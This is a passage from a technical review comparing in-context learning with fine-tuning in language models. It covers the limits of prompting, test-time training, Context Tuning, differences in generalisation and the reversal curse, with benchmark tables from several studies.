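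The limit matters less for tasks where the model can copy the label of a similar example, such as classifying bank queries. A prompt with many examples adds a separate term for each of its tokens, and the model can attend to different examples for different questions. The limit applies when the model has to relate the parts of the question to each other in a way it hasn't learned, as in sorting.

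### Deeper networks and freely chosen prompts

The derivation assumes that the question's activations stay the same, which is only guaranteed in the first layer. By the second, the added tokens have changed those activations, so they can change the scores too. Later proofs show that, through this and other exceptions, a prompt can do far more than the derivation suggests. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) themselves proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that the right prefix can make even a single attention head approximate any continuous function. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the number of layers their construction needs for functions that turn one sequence into another grows in direct proportion to the sequence's length.

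Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the network doesn't even need pretraining. They take one attention layer with random weights and calculate added vectors that make it compute a weighted average:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ K(x, xₖ) yₖ / Σₖ K(x, xₖ)

Each added vector stands for a location xₖ and the desired output yₖ there. K gives more weight to locations close to the input x. With enough vectors, the average can follow any function that doesn't change too abruptly. This is compatible with the derivation above because the input is a single vector, with no other parts whose relative shares would need to change.

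These proofs allow vectors that correspond to no word, and ordinary text is more restricted. Petrov and colleagues (2023) show this by counting. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible rules for answering one token with another, but a one-token prompt can select at most three of them. In a specially built network, one freely chosen vector can select any of the 27. The restriction weakens as prompts get longer, since there are 27 possible three-token prompts.

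The proofs also don't show that a list of examples is the right prompt, or that a real language model resembles the networks in the constructions. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use the Bayesian account in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* to argue that for some tasks, no prompt can make a pretrained model predict optimally, and only changing the weights can. Prompts therefore seem able to control some fixed networks almost completely, but we don't know how close any particular language model comes to that.

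### Tasks with many steps

A model with 24 layers can carry out only a limited number of operations in a row before it outputs a token, however long the question is. This makes it hard to answer immediately when each step of the problem depends on the one before.

Deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones gets harder for a network as the string gets longer. The network could combine digits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes five rounds for 20 digits and ten for 1,000, so a long enough string needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. The network could also use attention to average the digits, but later layers would have to turn small differences in the average into opposite answers. For 20 digits, ten ones give an average of 0.50 and eleven give 0.55. For 1,000 digits, the difference is only 0.001.

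Written reasoning helps because the model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. If it writes down whether the count is even or odd after each digit, each step needs only the last result and the next digit, and longer problems get more computation. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. This result depends on the model writing as many steps as the computation takes, because a fixed number of layers couldn't compute every such function in one pass.

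Fine-tuning doesn't add layers, so this limit should lower accuracy with both methods and can't by itself explain a gap between them. It is consistent with the results on Multi-Step Arithmetic, where neither kind of training worked when Gemma-2 27B had to answer immediately. But it doesn't explain why the same model learned the parity task only through training, because the model already wrote "Even" or "Odd" after each digit, and fine-tuning succeeded with the same number of layers.

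Evidence on whether examples still help reasoning models is limited and mixed. Chung and colleagues found that worked solutions helped such models on geometry problems. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% without examples and 66.5% with a few on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about what courts decided in earlier cases. With 200 questions, that drop is within the margin of error. Saka also scored the probability of each option directly, so the model could not reason in writing.

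### Training briefly on the prompt's own examples

Test-time training updates the weights on the examples in a prompt just before the model answers, and discards the update afterwards. If accuracy rises, the examples probably contained something that the fixed model hadn't used. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, do it this way for a prompt with ten examples:

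1. Take out one example and put the other nine in a prompt, in random order.
2. Train a LoRA correction to predict the missing answer from that prompt.
3. Repeat with other examples left out and other orders.
4. Put all ten examples in the prompt and ask the real question.

In symbols, the training lowers

L(θ) = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | all examples except j, xⱼ; θ)

They also train on the answers inside each prompt. The combined method that did so well with Gemma-2 uses the same idea, but with up to 150 examples per task.

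On the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9% without examples, 50.5% with ten in the prompt, and 57.8% after test-time training on those ten. The 7.3-point gain from training is well above the standard error, which was about 0.4 points over five draws of examples. The effect varied a lot between tasks. Training raised accuracy by at least 5 points on nine tasks, including 20 to 50 points on a few such as matching brackets, and lowered it by at least 2 points on two. The largest loss was on evaluating true-or-false expressions, from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps more with structured patterns than with step-by-step calculation, but they call the reason for the variation an open question.

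Akyürek and colleagues also tested the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles show the model two to seven pairs of coloured grids and ask it to apply the same transformation to a new grid. They first fine-tuned the models on other puzzles. Adding test-time training and a voting procedure then raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 18.3% to 47.1% on 400 puzzles. Combined with other researchers' models, the method reached 61.9%, close to the average human score of 60.2%. They list 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, so 61.9% is no longer an especially high score.

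Only part of the ARC gain comes from unused information in the examples. The training data also included rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the grids, which add the researchers' own knowledge that these changes leave the puzzle's logic the same. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, training increased the number of solved puzzles about sixfold, but more than half of those puzzles went unsolved without the altered copies. The BIG-Bench Hard results are not affected by this added knowledge because the training used no such copies.

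### Training the stored examples instead of the weights

When a model reads a prompt, each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token, which later tokens use to compute attention scores and outputs. Software usually stores these keys and values so that it doesn't have to process the prompt's examples again. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) train the stored keys and values and leave the model's weights unchanged. They start with the keys and values that the model computed from the examples, then adjust them by gradient descent to make the examples' answers more probable. When the model predicts an example's answer, they hide that example's keys and values so that the model can't copy the answer from them.

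| Method | Mixed language tasks (GPT-2) | MMLU (Llama 3.2 3B) | BIG-Bench Hard (Llama 3 8B) | ARC (Llama 3.2 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.9 | 35.8 | 40.9 | 1.0 |
| In-context learning | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| LoRA | 42.8 | 40.1 | 51.7 | 13.5 |
| Prefix-tuning, equally many trained numbers | 41.1 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 20.5 |
| Test-time training | 44.1 | 43.6 | 57.8 | 23.8 |
| Context Tuning | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
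| Test-time training, then Context Tuning | 47.6 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 25.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Lu and colleagues. Each task has 16 examples in the first two columns, 10 in the third and usually fewer than four in the last. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.*

Context Tuning matches test-time training on all four benchmarks, in about half the training time or less. Yet it can change only the terms that the examples add to each attention layer, which is the restriction in the derivation by Petrov and colleagues. So the gap between prompting and test-time training on these benchmarks seems more likely to arise because the model's single pass over the examples produces keys and values that could be much better than because of that restriction.

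The starting point matters a great deal. Ordinary prefix-tuning, which starts from the embeddings of random tokens, scores about 5 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard with the same number of trained values. Training details also matter. When Lu and colleagues trained without hiding the example being predicted and without randomly dropping some of the stored tokens, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 51.4%, only about a point above in-context learning.

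Context Tuning also improved larger models, raising the BIG-Bench Hard scores of five models with 12 to 32 billion parameters by 3 to 6 points over in-context learning. For example, Qwen3-32B went from 63.1% to 69.1%. Some of the five are reasoning models, but they were told to give only the answer, so these scores don't show what training would add to written reasoning.

### Whether the update only teaches the answer format

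Training on ten examples might raise accuracy only because the model learns to write answers in a format the scoring program accepts. Wrongly formatted answers seemed to be a problem for the fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B. If format explained all of the improvement from test-time training, the improvement would show only that the prompted model used the wrong answer format, not that it had missed anything about the task.

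Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Akyürek and colleagues got higher accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by training one LoRA correction on all the tasks together than by training a separate one for each task. A shared habit, such as answering in the right form, could explain that result, but so could overlap between the tasks, since several are versions of the same puzzle. Lu and colleagues found that Context Tuning still beat in-context learning when they replaced up to 75% of the examples' answers with wrong options. At 75%, if each question has four options and the wrong ones are equally common, the right option appears no more often than any other, so any lead that remains can't come from the answers.

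The rest of the evidence suggests that format isn't the main cause. Training on the ten questions and answers one at a time also shows the model the right format, but it reached only 51.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 57.8% for test-time training. On MMLU and the mixed language tasks, Lu and colleagues picked whichever listed option the model found most probable, so no answer could be invalid. Test-time training still beat in-context learning by 2.4 points on MMLU and 8.5 on the mixed language tasks. The larger gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 barely benefits from examples in a prompt and plain LoRA achieves most of the same gain. Training could also correct a general preference for certain options, which isn't quite the same as learning the task.

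ARC is another check on whether training only teaches the format, because every puzzle uses the same grid format and the models had already practised on other puzzles. Models given one weight update shared across all puzzles solved 24% fewer of them than models given a separate update for each puzzle, so training taught more than the format.

The most convincing result comes from Lu and colleagues, who gave Llama 3 8B longer prompts, with 25, 50 and 100 examples of eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

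| Examples | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 48.7 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| Context Tuning, 20 epochs | 54.0 | 58.6 | 61.1 |

*Average accuracy in per cent, from Lu and colleagues.*

A model hardly needs more than 25 examples to learn how to write an answer. Adding 75 more made in-context learning slightly worse but raised the fine-tuned model's score by 7 points, so the added examples must have contained useful information that the prompted model didn't use.

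Individual answers also show that training can correct more than the format. In one alphabetical sorting problem, the model produced a well-formed list before any training but put "panicking" before "padre". After 20 training steps, it had the right order. Lu and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations, so the examples show only that such corrections are possible.

Overall, format probably accounts for part of the gain, and for most of it on some tasks, but not for the whole average.

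### What small weight updates fail to store

A weight update can also fail to improve the model's performance on the task. Saka tested an older technique, on models released up to 2026, in which the model reads a document in chunks, usually of 128 tokens. After each chunk, it takes one gradient step to make the text it just read more probable. The steps change one set of matrices in the last quarter of the layers.

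Over a whole book, these weight updates lowered the loss of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B by 5 to 8%. Qwen3-1.7B did better with the updates and a 2,000-token window than with no updates and the full 32,000 tokens. The loss of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B fell by less than 1%. Three quarters of the layers in these two models use a kind of attention that changes a running memory with each token, by a rule much like a gradient step. Saka concludes that these layers already do what the weight updates would have done. That would be a fairly literal case of gradient descent in the activations, but the newer Qwen models may also differ from Qwen3 in training data, which could explain the smaller improvement.

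The lower loss didn't lead to better answers. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find facts in a long text, Qwen3.8-27B got 87% with the whole text and 40% with only the end of it. After its weights were updated on the whole text, it got 38%. Training on four CaseHOLD examples also didn't improve accuracy without a prompt, which was 73% before training and 72% after. Saka thinks the updates capture a document's vocabulary and style but not its facts.

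Repeating a fact 20 times in training did store it, but mostly in the layout of the training text. Qwen3.8-27B answered 78% of reworded questions correctly in that layout, but only 30% in a chat layout. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80% correctly in the chat layout, so the suspicion about format is largely right for this kind of update.

The updates by Akyürek and colleagues may not have the same weakness. Saka trained the model to predict all of the text, whereas Akyürek and colleagues trained it to answer a question with the help of other examples, which they kept in the prompt at test time. Saka's results suggest that the training goal matters. After training on the text of a rule, Qwen3-8B could recite the rule but not apply it, and it sorted new cases no better than chance. When Saka instead trained it to reproduce the judgments it had made with the rule in its prompt, it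 did almost as well without the rule in the prompt as with it (an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.84).

Weights can also store information that the model doesn't use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, trained Qwen3.5-27B on short invented facts, and it recalled 1.5% of them. When they tied each fact to a random code during training, then included the code in the question with an instruction to use what it referred to, recall rose to 75.6%. So when an update fails, the examples may still contain information the model could learn, and the training may even have stored some of it.

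More labelled data made a clearer difference. On CaseHOLD, Qwen3-8B scored 74.5% after LoRA training on 256 examples and 77.5% after training on 1,024, which is 8.5 points above its score without examples. Fine-tuning produced a gain here that a short prompt didn't, though Saka didn't try a prompt with hundreds of cases.

### Training a model to learn from prompts

If the weakness lies in how a model uses its examples, a developer could train it once to use them better and then go back to prompting. *You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ManyICL, which fills Mistral 7B's 32,000-token window with examples from one dataset and trains the model to predict every answer in the sequence. Later answers have more examples before them, so a single sequence trains the model on prompts of every length.

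In one experiment, a model was trained with LoRA on 29 datasets and tested on 14 others. For comparison, a separate LoRA adapter was trained on each of the 14.

| Held-out task | Mistral 7B, prompted | Trained on five-example prompts | ManyICL | LoRA trained on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic-150 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| Banking-77 | 55.8 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
| Whether one text implies another | 78.9 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
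| Question answering | 80.1 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| School mathematics | 43.5 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Summarization | 30.1 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 33.0 |

*Scores out of 100, from He and colleagues. The first three columns of scores give the best result over all prompt lengths.*

ManyICL comes within 1 to 4 points of separate training but doesn't catch up in any row. Choosing the best prompt length after seeing the results slightly favours the prompted models. The number of examples probably favours separate training, since the prompts held at most about 1,500, while He and colleagues assume a typical 8,000 per task when they estimate its cost. So the comparison doesn't meet the definition of a match in either direction.

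Most of the improvement on Banking-77 may come from giving valid labels more often. When Bertsch and colleagues allowed only valid labels, a long-context Llama-2 of the same size did almost as well as ManyICL, without any such training. The gains on other tasks are smaller and harder to explain that way.

The skill partly carries over to new kinds of task. When He and colleagues removed all classification datasets from the training, the model did worse than the original model on Banking-77 with fewer than 200 examples but much better with more. Removing the datasets about implication barely changed the results on implication tasks. But removing the summarization data nearly eliminated the gain on summarization.

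### Which examples to train on

Training a model on prompts that contain examples doesn't always teach it to use them. To find out why randomly chosen examples fail to teach this, *Contrast Matters* measured throughout training how similar a model's answers were with and without random examples, and how closely it followed a relevant example when the prompt contained one.

Models trained with random examples in the prompt used relevant ones less and less as training went on. An unrelated example rarely helps with the question, so the model can lower its loss faster by learning the task in its weights. When the test prompt included a close match, these models did worse than ones trained without any examples in the prompt. Models trained with similar examples kept using the prompt but learned less of the task in their weights.

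Shuffling the answers so that each belonged to the wrong question revealed that the models tended to copy answers blindly. The training mixture that avoided these problems included prompts with only random examples, prompts with only similar ones, and prompts with one similar example among random ones. This mixture rewards the model for checking whether an example is relevant before relying on it.

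These results come mostly from translation and may not apply to tasks where the examples mainly show a shared rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined method used random examples and still gained a lot from having them in the prompt.

### How fine-tuning can damage in-context learning

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to learn from later prompts, as it did in Qwen2.5-0.5B. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses how this can happen in a simplified transformer that learns linear rules from examples. The transformer's attention layer has no softmax, so its best weights can be calculated exactly.

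They fine-tune this model to apply one rule without examples, then test it on that rule and on the opposite rule, in which every sign is reversed. In the table, 0% is the best possible result and 100% is the result of always answering zero. The formulas depend on the number of input variables, here 16.

| What the training changes | Trained rule, no examples | Trained rule, many examples | Opposite rule, many examples |
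|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained model) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All attention weights | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the value matrix | 10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Only the value matrix, using prompts with and without examples | 10% | 0% | 1% |

*Share of the avoidable error that remains, calculated from the formulas of Lee and colleagues for an unlimited number of examples.*

Fine-tuning all the attention weights gives the model a perfect score on prompts without examples but makes it useless on prompts with them, even for the rule it was trained on. Fine-tuning only the value matrix leaves some error on prompts without examples but preserves nearly all of the model's in-context ability. Adding prompts with examples to the training improves results on the trained rule but slightly worsens them on the opposite rule.

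As Petrov and colleagues described, a prompt can't directly change which tokens a head attends to, but fine-tuning can. This can also be a drawback, because the model needs its existing attention patterns to read examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning on prompts without examples does nothing to preserve those patterns.

Real models lose far less than 100%, and they have many layers and softmax attention, so the table shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. Lee and colleagues report that experiments on real datasets show an effect in the same direction. They also point out that in the original LoRA experiments, adapting only the value matrix was about as accurate as adapting all the attention matrices on a task that involved writing database queries. On a task like that, a developer could protect in-context learning by adapting only the value matrix, with little loss of fine-tuning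 accuracy.

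## Equal accuracy, different generalisation

In-context learning and fine-tuning may teach a model different rules even when their accuracy matches on one test set. Suppose the model gets two labelled pairs of numbers, (20, 70) → Baz and (80, 30) → Rud. Baz could mean that the first number is below 50, that the second number is above 50, or that the second number is the larger one. All three rules fit both examples and give Baz for (10, 90), but for (30, 20) the first rule gives Baz and the other two give Rud.

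A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it prefers when several fit the examples equally well. If in-context learning and fine-tuning have different inductive biases, they can be equally accurate on a test made of items like (10, 90) but differ widely in accuracy on one made of items like (30, 20).

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) trained small transformers on artificial data and tested them on a combination of features they hadn't seen. For example, blue circles and blue squares might have label 0 and red squares label 1. A learner that looks for a simple rule uses colour and gives a red circle label 1. A learner that goes by similarity has no clear answer, because a red circle shares its colour with the red squares and its shape with the blue circles. The transformers followed the rule when they had learned the examples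 in their weights, but went by similarity when the examples were in the context. Pretraining on sequences that required rules removed the preference for similarity, so this preference isn't a fixed property of in-context learning.

### Pairs of numbers divided by a line

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in Llama-3-8B. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the possible inputs form a grid of 10,000 points. A straight line divides the grid into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud" because neither word has a meaning that could help the model. When the line is at 0°, the label depends only on the second number, at 90° only on the first, and at 45° on which number is larger.

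The model got up to 200 examples of each class, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Both methods used the same examples in the same order, and fine-tuning started from a fresh copy of the pretrained model for each number of examples. Accuracy was measured on the whole grid, and the examples made up at most 4% of it. With the line at 30°, the two methods improved at about the same rate and reached similar accuracy. The fine-tuned model gave its answers higher probabilities.

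The errors were different, though. The prompted model tended to repeat the label of an example that shared a number with the question. If an example labelled (20, 70) as Baz, the model was more likely to answer Baz for other pairs with 20 first or 70 second. It also tended to simply compare the two numbers. Both tendencies were strongest with few examples but still detectable with 200 per class.

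This matters for a test because a model that only compares the two numbers would get every point right with the line at 45°. If the line passes through the middle of the grid, it would get about 89% right at 30°, 75% at 0° and 50% at 135°. Llama-3-8B was not that extreme, but its in-context accuracy was higher at 45°, where comparing the numbers is correct, and at 0° and 90°, where copying a label along a row or column of the grid is correct. At 30° and 60°, the line that best fitted the model's answers was tilted towards 45°.

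Fine-tuning was also more accurate at 0°, 45° and 90° than at other angles, but its answers were less tilted towards 45°. Confavreux and colleagues point out that fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights, so it may inherit some of the same biases. In this experiment, the two methods therefore differ more clearly in their errors than in their overall accuracy.

Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 3 showed the same two tendencies when learning in context, although several of the newer and larger models were less accurate than Llama-3-8B. When adjectives ordered from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers, Llama-3-8B learned much more slowly and the tendencies were weaker. The angle made less difference when the boundary wasn't a single straight line.

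Ghosh and colleagues measured inductive bias in another way, by correlating the probabilities that the prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model assigned to the same strings. The two versions had similar biases when both had partly learned an artificial language, and diverged as they learned it better. This may be because a model that has learned little still relies on its pretraining, whichever method is used. If so, the two methods are most likely to produce similar biases when the model hasn't learned much from either.

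### Labels that alternate

The model can also learn a rule from the order of the labels. When Confavreux and colleagues strictly alternated the classes in the prompt (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud), the model answered Baz to every question that followed, even for pairs the prompt had labelled Rud. This happened in all ten random draws of examples. A repeating pattern of eight labels had little or no effect.

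This apparent failure is consistent with the prompt, since the labels alternate and Baz comes next in the sequence. On the Bayesian account, the model may have a higher prior for alternating lists than for lines through a grid of numbers, and the examples can't correct this because they support both rules equally well. An experimenter who alternates two classes to keep them balanced could get a score near 50% and wrongly conclude that in-context learning can't do the task. Shuffling the examples avoids the problem. Fine-tuning on separate examples should avoid it too, since each example then contains no earlier labels to continue.

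### What happens to the inputs inside the model

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's activations for different inputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Activations in the early layers were similar under both methods. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. Activations for (10, 90) and (30, 60) would be nearly the same if both pairs were labelled Baz.

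The prompted model kept different inputs distinct throughout its layers. Its activations for pairs from the prompt were also more similar to one another, regardless of label, than to its activations for new pairs in the same class.

The collapse accompanied better performance and continued after accuracy levelled off. LoRA weakened it, but freezing the final matrix, which turns activations into token scores, did not prevent it. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between the methods.

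Collapsing the inputs doesn't hurt performance on the trained task, which needs only the label, but it could if the model later had to use the same numbers for something else, such as adding them. Confavreux and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will make such transfer harder, but their evidence is a correlation between activations and errors. They didn't test whether preventing the collapse would change how the model generalises, or try every training setting that might prevent it.

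### Problems with a hidden shortcut

The problems that Yin and colleagues wrote also fit more than one rule. In arithmetic, for example, a model can calculate the whole expression or learn to ignore the part that is always multiplied by zero. The arithmetic results differ from those for the other three tasks.

| Task | Baseline | Fine-tuning | In-context learning | Models in which in-context learning did better |
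|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 27.3 | 74.7 | 59.3 | 3 of 7 |
| Predicting what a program outputs | 37.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 | 7 of 7 |
| Relations between several things | 36.3 | 48.5 | 66.3 | 7 of 7 |
| True-or-false expressions | 58.5 | 56.5 | 68.4 | 7 of 7 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven models of Yin and colleagues.*

On arithmetic, fine-tuning raised Qwen1.5-0.5B's accuracy from 22.2% to 88.4%, while in-context learning raised it to 50.1%. A model that small is unlikely to have become good at long calculations in one pass through 1,600 problems, so it probably learned to skip the irrelevant part of each problem. Fine-tuning can therefore find a hidden shortcut, and it did so better than in-context learning in four of the seven models.

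Ghosh and colleagues' objection that one epoch of training was too little therefore doesn't hold for the arithmetic shortcut, at least in some models. It may still hold for the other three tasks, where longer training might have closed the gaps.

A test with arithmetic expressions from outside the training range gives better evidence about generalisation. The training expressions had at most ten terms. On ordinary test items, Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 89.9% after fine-tuning and 63.4% with in-context learning. On items outside the training range, it scored 32.1% and 34.5%, so fine-tuning's 26-point lead disappeared. When the examples also came from the new range, the scores were 88.2% and 62.3%. The new items were no harder to learn, but what the model had learned from the original examples didn't carry over to them with either method.

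The same test on true-or-false expressions is less informative. The fine-tuned model scored 0.1%, although guessing would give about 50%, so nearly all of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Yin and colleagues also used examples that had a shortcut and then tested problems that didn't. They found that in-context learning was better at exploiting the shortcut without losing accuracy on problems without one.

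### The reversal curse

The largest differences between the two methods come from questions about facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked the model questions in the same order as the training sentences and in the opposite order.

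| Order in the sentence | Fine-tuned, same order | Fine-tuned, reversed | Sentence in the prompt, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

*Accuracy of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 in per cent, from Berglund and colleagues.*

A fine-tuned model that could identify Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time" could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher a probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried other training settings, more wordings of the facts, a larger dataset, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped.

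The task was easier in context than after fine-tuning in this experiment, because the prompt contained the one sentence needed to answer the question and three worked examples of a reversal. But even GPT-3 with 350 million weights scored at least 96% this way, so the reasoning itself isn't hard for these models.

The training loss suggests why fine-tuning fails. For a sentence with A first and B second, the loss is, leaving out the words in between,

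L = − log p(A) − log p(B | A)

The reversed question depends on p(A | B), which doesn't appear in this formula, so training doesn't directly raise it. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find A whichever way the question is asked. Berglund and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call it only a sketch.

A swap is a fair test only when the original statement implies the swapped one. "Eagles are birds" doesn't imply that birds are eagles, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse only for relations that have a valid inverse. The invented descriptions meet this condition, since each was meant to fit only one person.

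*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found the same problem in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy on reversed questions was near 0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the invented people, accuracy rose to 45.0% when each training text began with a copy of the sentence in which some parts were hidden and the model had to fill them in. If the hidden parts never included the name, accuracy fell back to zero. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts.

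### Whole datasets in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on a whole dataset. To make the comparison fair, they put all the training documents in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than only the relevant fact. For the largest datasets, they used a random eighth of the documents in the prompt. The datasets used invented people and nonsense words to keep the model from relying on knowledge from pretraining.

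| Dataset | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 3,600 short documents | Pick the right name for a description | In-context learning almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Comparisons | 100 statements, each in 10 documents | Reverse "femp are more dangerous than glon" | In-context learning ahead, by less |
| Syllogisms | 69 documents with two premises each | Pick the conclusion from six statements | In-context learning well ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
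| Hierarchy of categories | 2,200 articles about 110 categories | Rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms and new categories | In-context learning moderately ahead overall |

*Datasets and results from Lampinen and colleagues.*

One syllogism has the premises "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the model has to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on these syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word associations alone can produce the right conclusion for some types of syllogism but not for most.

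The near-zero score on the invented people is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce in training, and these were wrong answers in the test. With other wrong names, the score might have been closer to 25%, but that still wouldn't show that the model had learned the reversed facts.

In-context learning's advantage also depends on the words used. Its accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the names of the invented people with nonsense. This could explain its smaller lead on comparisons, and is consistent with its weak results on rare tokens in the artificial languages.

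Fine-tuning did as well or better in a few cases. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, it beat in-context learning on some parts of the category test, including syllogisms. For new categories, where the training data gave only the parent category, the larger model did poorly with both methods, and in-context learning added very little. Fine-tuning also got some reversals right in this dataset. This may be because a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can infer from the wings alone that an eagle is a bird.

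In-context learning also had a limited advantage on a task that taught a procedure instead of facts. The model had to transform mathematical expressions using invented rules, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ. In-context learning was better with few examples, but its score stayed about the same as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. Both methods handled new combinations of the rules about as well as familiar ones.

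### Adding the missing inferences to the training data

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write the reversed fact down. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve fine-tuning:

1. They asked a language model to rephrase each training sentence and to state what follows from it. From "trillips are taller than zax", it should infer "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. They put the whole training set in a prompt and asked for the consequences of one document, given all the others.
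3. They added the new sentences to the training data and fine-tuned on everything.

After this, fine-tuning was almost perfect on the invented people and often beat in-context learning on the category test. The method works because a written reversal puts p(A | B) into the loss, so the model trains on what had only been implied. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already improved performance on reversals more mechanically, by training on text in reversed word order while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

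Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences helped further. If a document has just stated a fact in other words, the model can predict the next sentence from that text, so training on the sentence changes the weights little.

The comparison is no longer equal, because fine-tuning now gets extra text and computation. The rephrasing instructions also contained examples of reversals, which were part of the test. A developer who didn't know what users would later ask might generate the wrong inferences.

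### Why a stored fact can be hard to use

Training on many reversals of other facts isn't enough to solve the problem. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models could recall the 200 facts in their original order and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they got almost none of the missing reversals right. They did very well on these when the researchers placed the relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones.

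That remedy doesn't require anyone to guess the later questions, but it assumes that a search will find the right document. It also depended on training texts that contained a fact together with its reverse, and without them accuracy was only about 12%. A version of the category test supports the explanation about eagles and wings. Models without retrieval reversed facts fairly well when related facts gave strong hints, and less well when the researchers weakened the hints.

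*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure on questions that needed two facts in sequence. For example, one fact names a protein found in embryos, another names the drug that targets that protein, and the question asks for the drug that targets a protein found in embryos. Six fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5 to 18% of these questions correctly. They got 77 to 98% right on questions that asked what two facts had in common, where the answer was one they had already learned to give.

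The researchers then copied the activations for the first item in the question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, the two-step score of Qwen2.5-7B on medical facts rose from 12% to 50%. The model had stored many of the facts it seemed unable to use, but in layers where they didn't help with the second step. Because the researchers chose the layers by their results, 50% is an upper limit for this method. Training a middle layer to resemble a deeper one nearly doubled two-step accuracy in Qwen2.5 without copying at test time.

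### Which tests favour each method

In-context learning tends to do better than fine-tuning on tests that require known information in a new form. The clearest cases are reversed questions and syllogisms, provided that the relevant text fits in the prompt and the model is good at using it. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B showed the same weakness, though more mildly, when its prompts were reworded.

Fine-tuning does best when there are enough training examples and the test questions have the same form as them. It also has an advantage when the prompt contains a misleading pattern, such as alternating labels, or when the model is too small to use a long prompt well.

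Testing on new data doesn't by itself favour either method. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments with OPT models, fine-tuning matched or beat in-context learning on out-of-distribution items, and the two methods did about equally well on altered grammars. In both cases the model still had to do the same kind of task as in training, whereas answering a reversed question means producing something that training never required.

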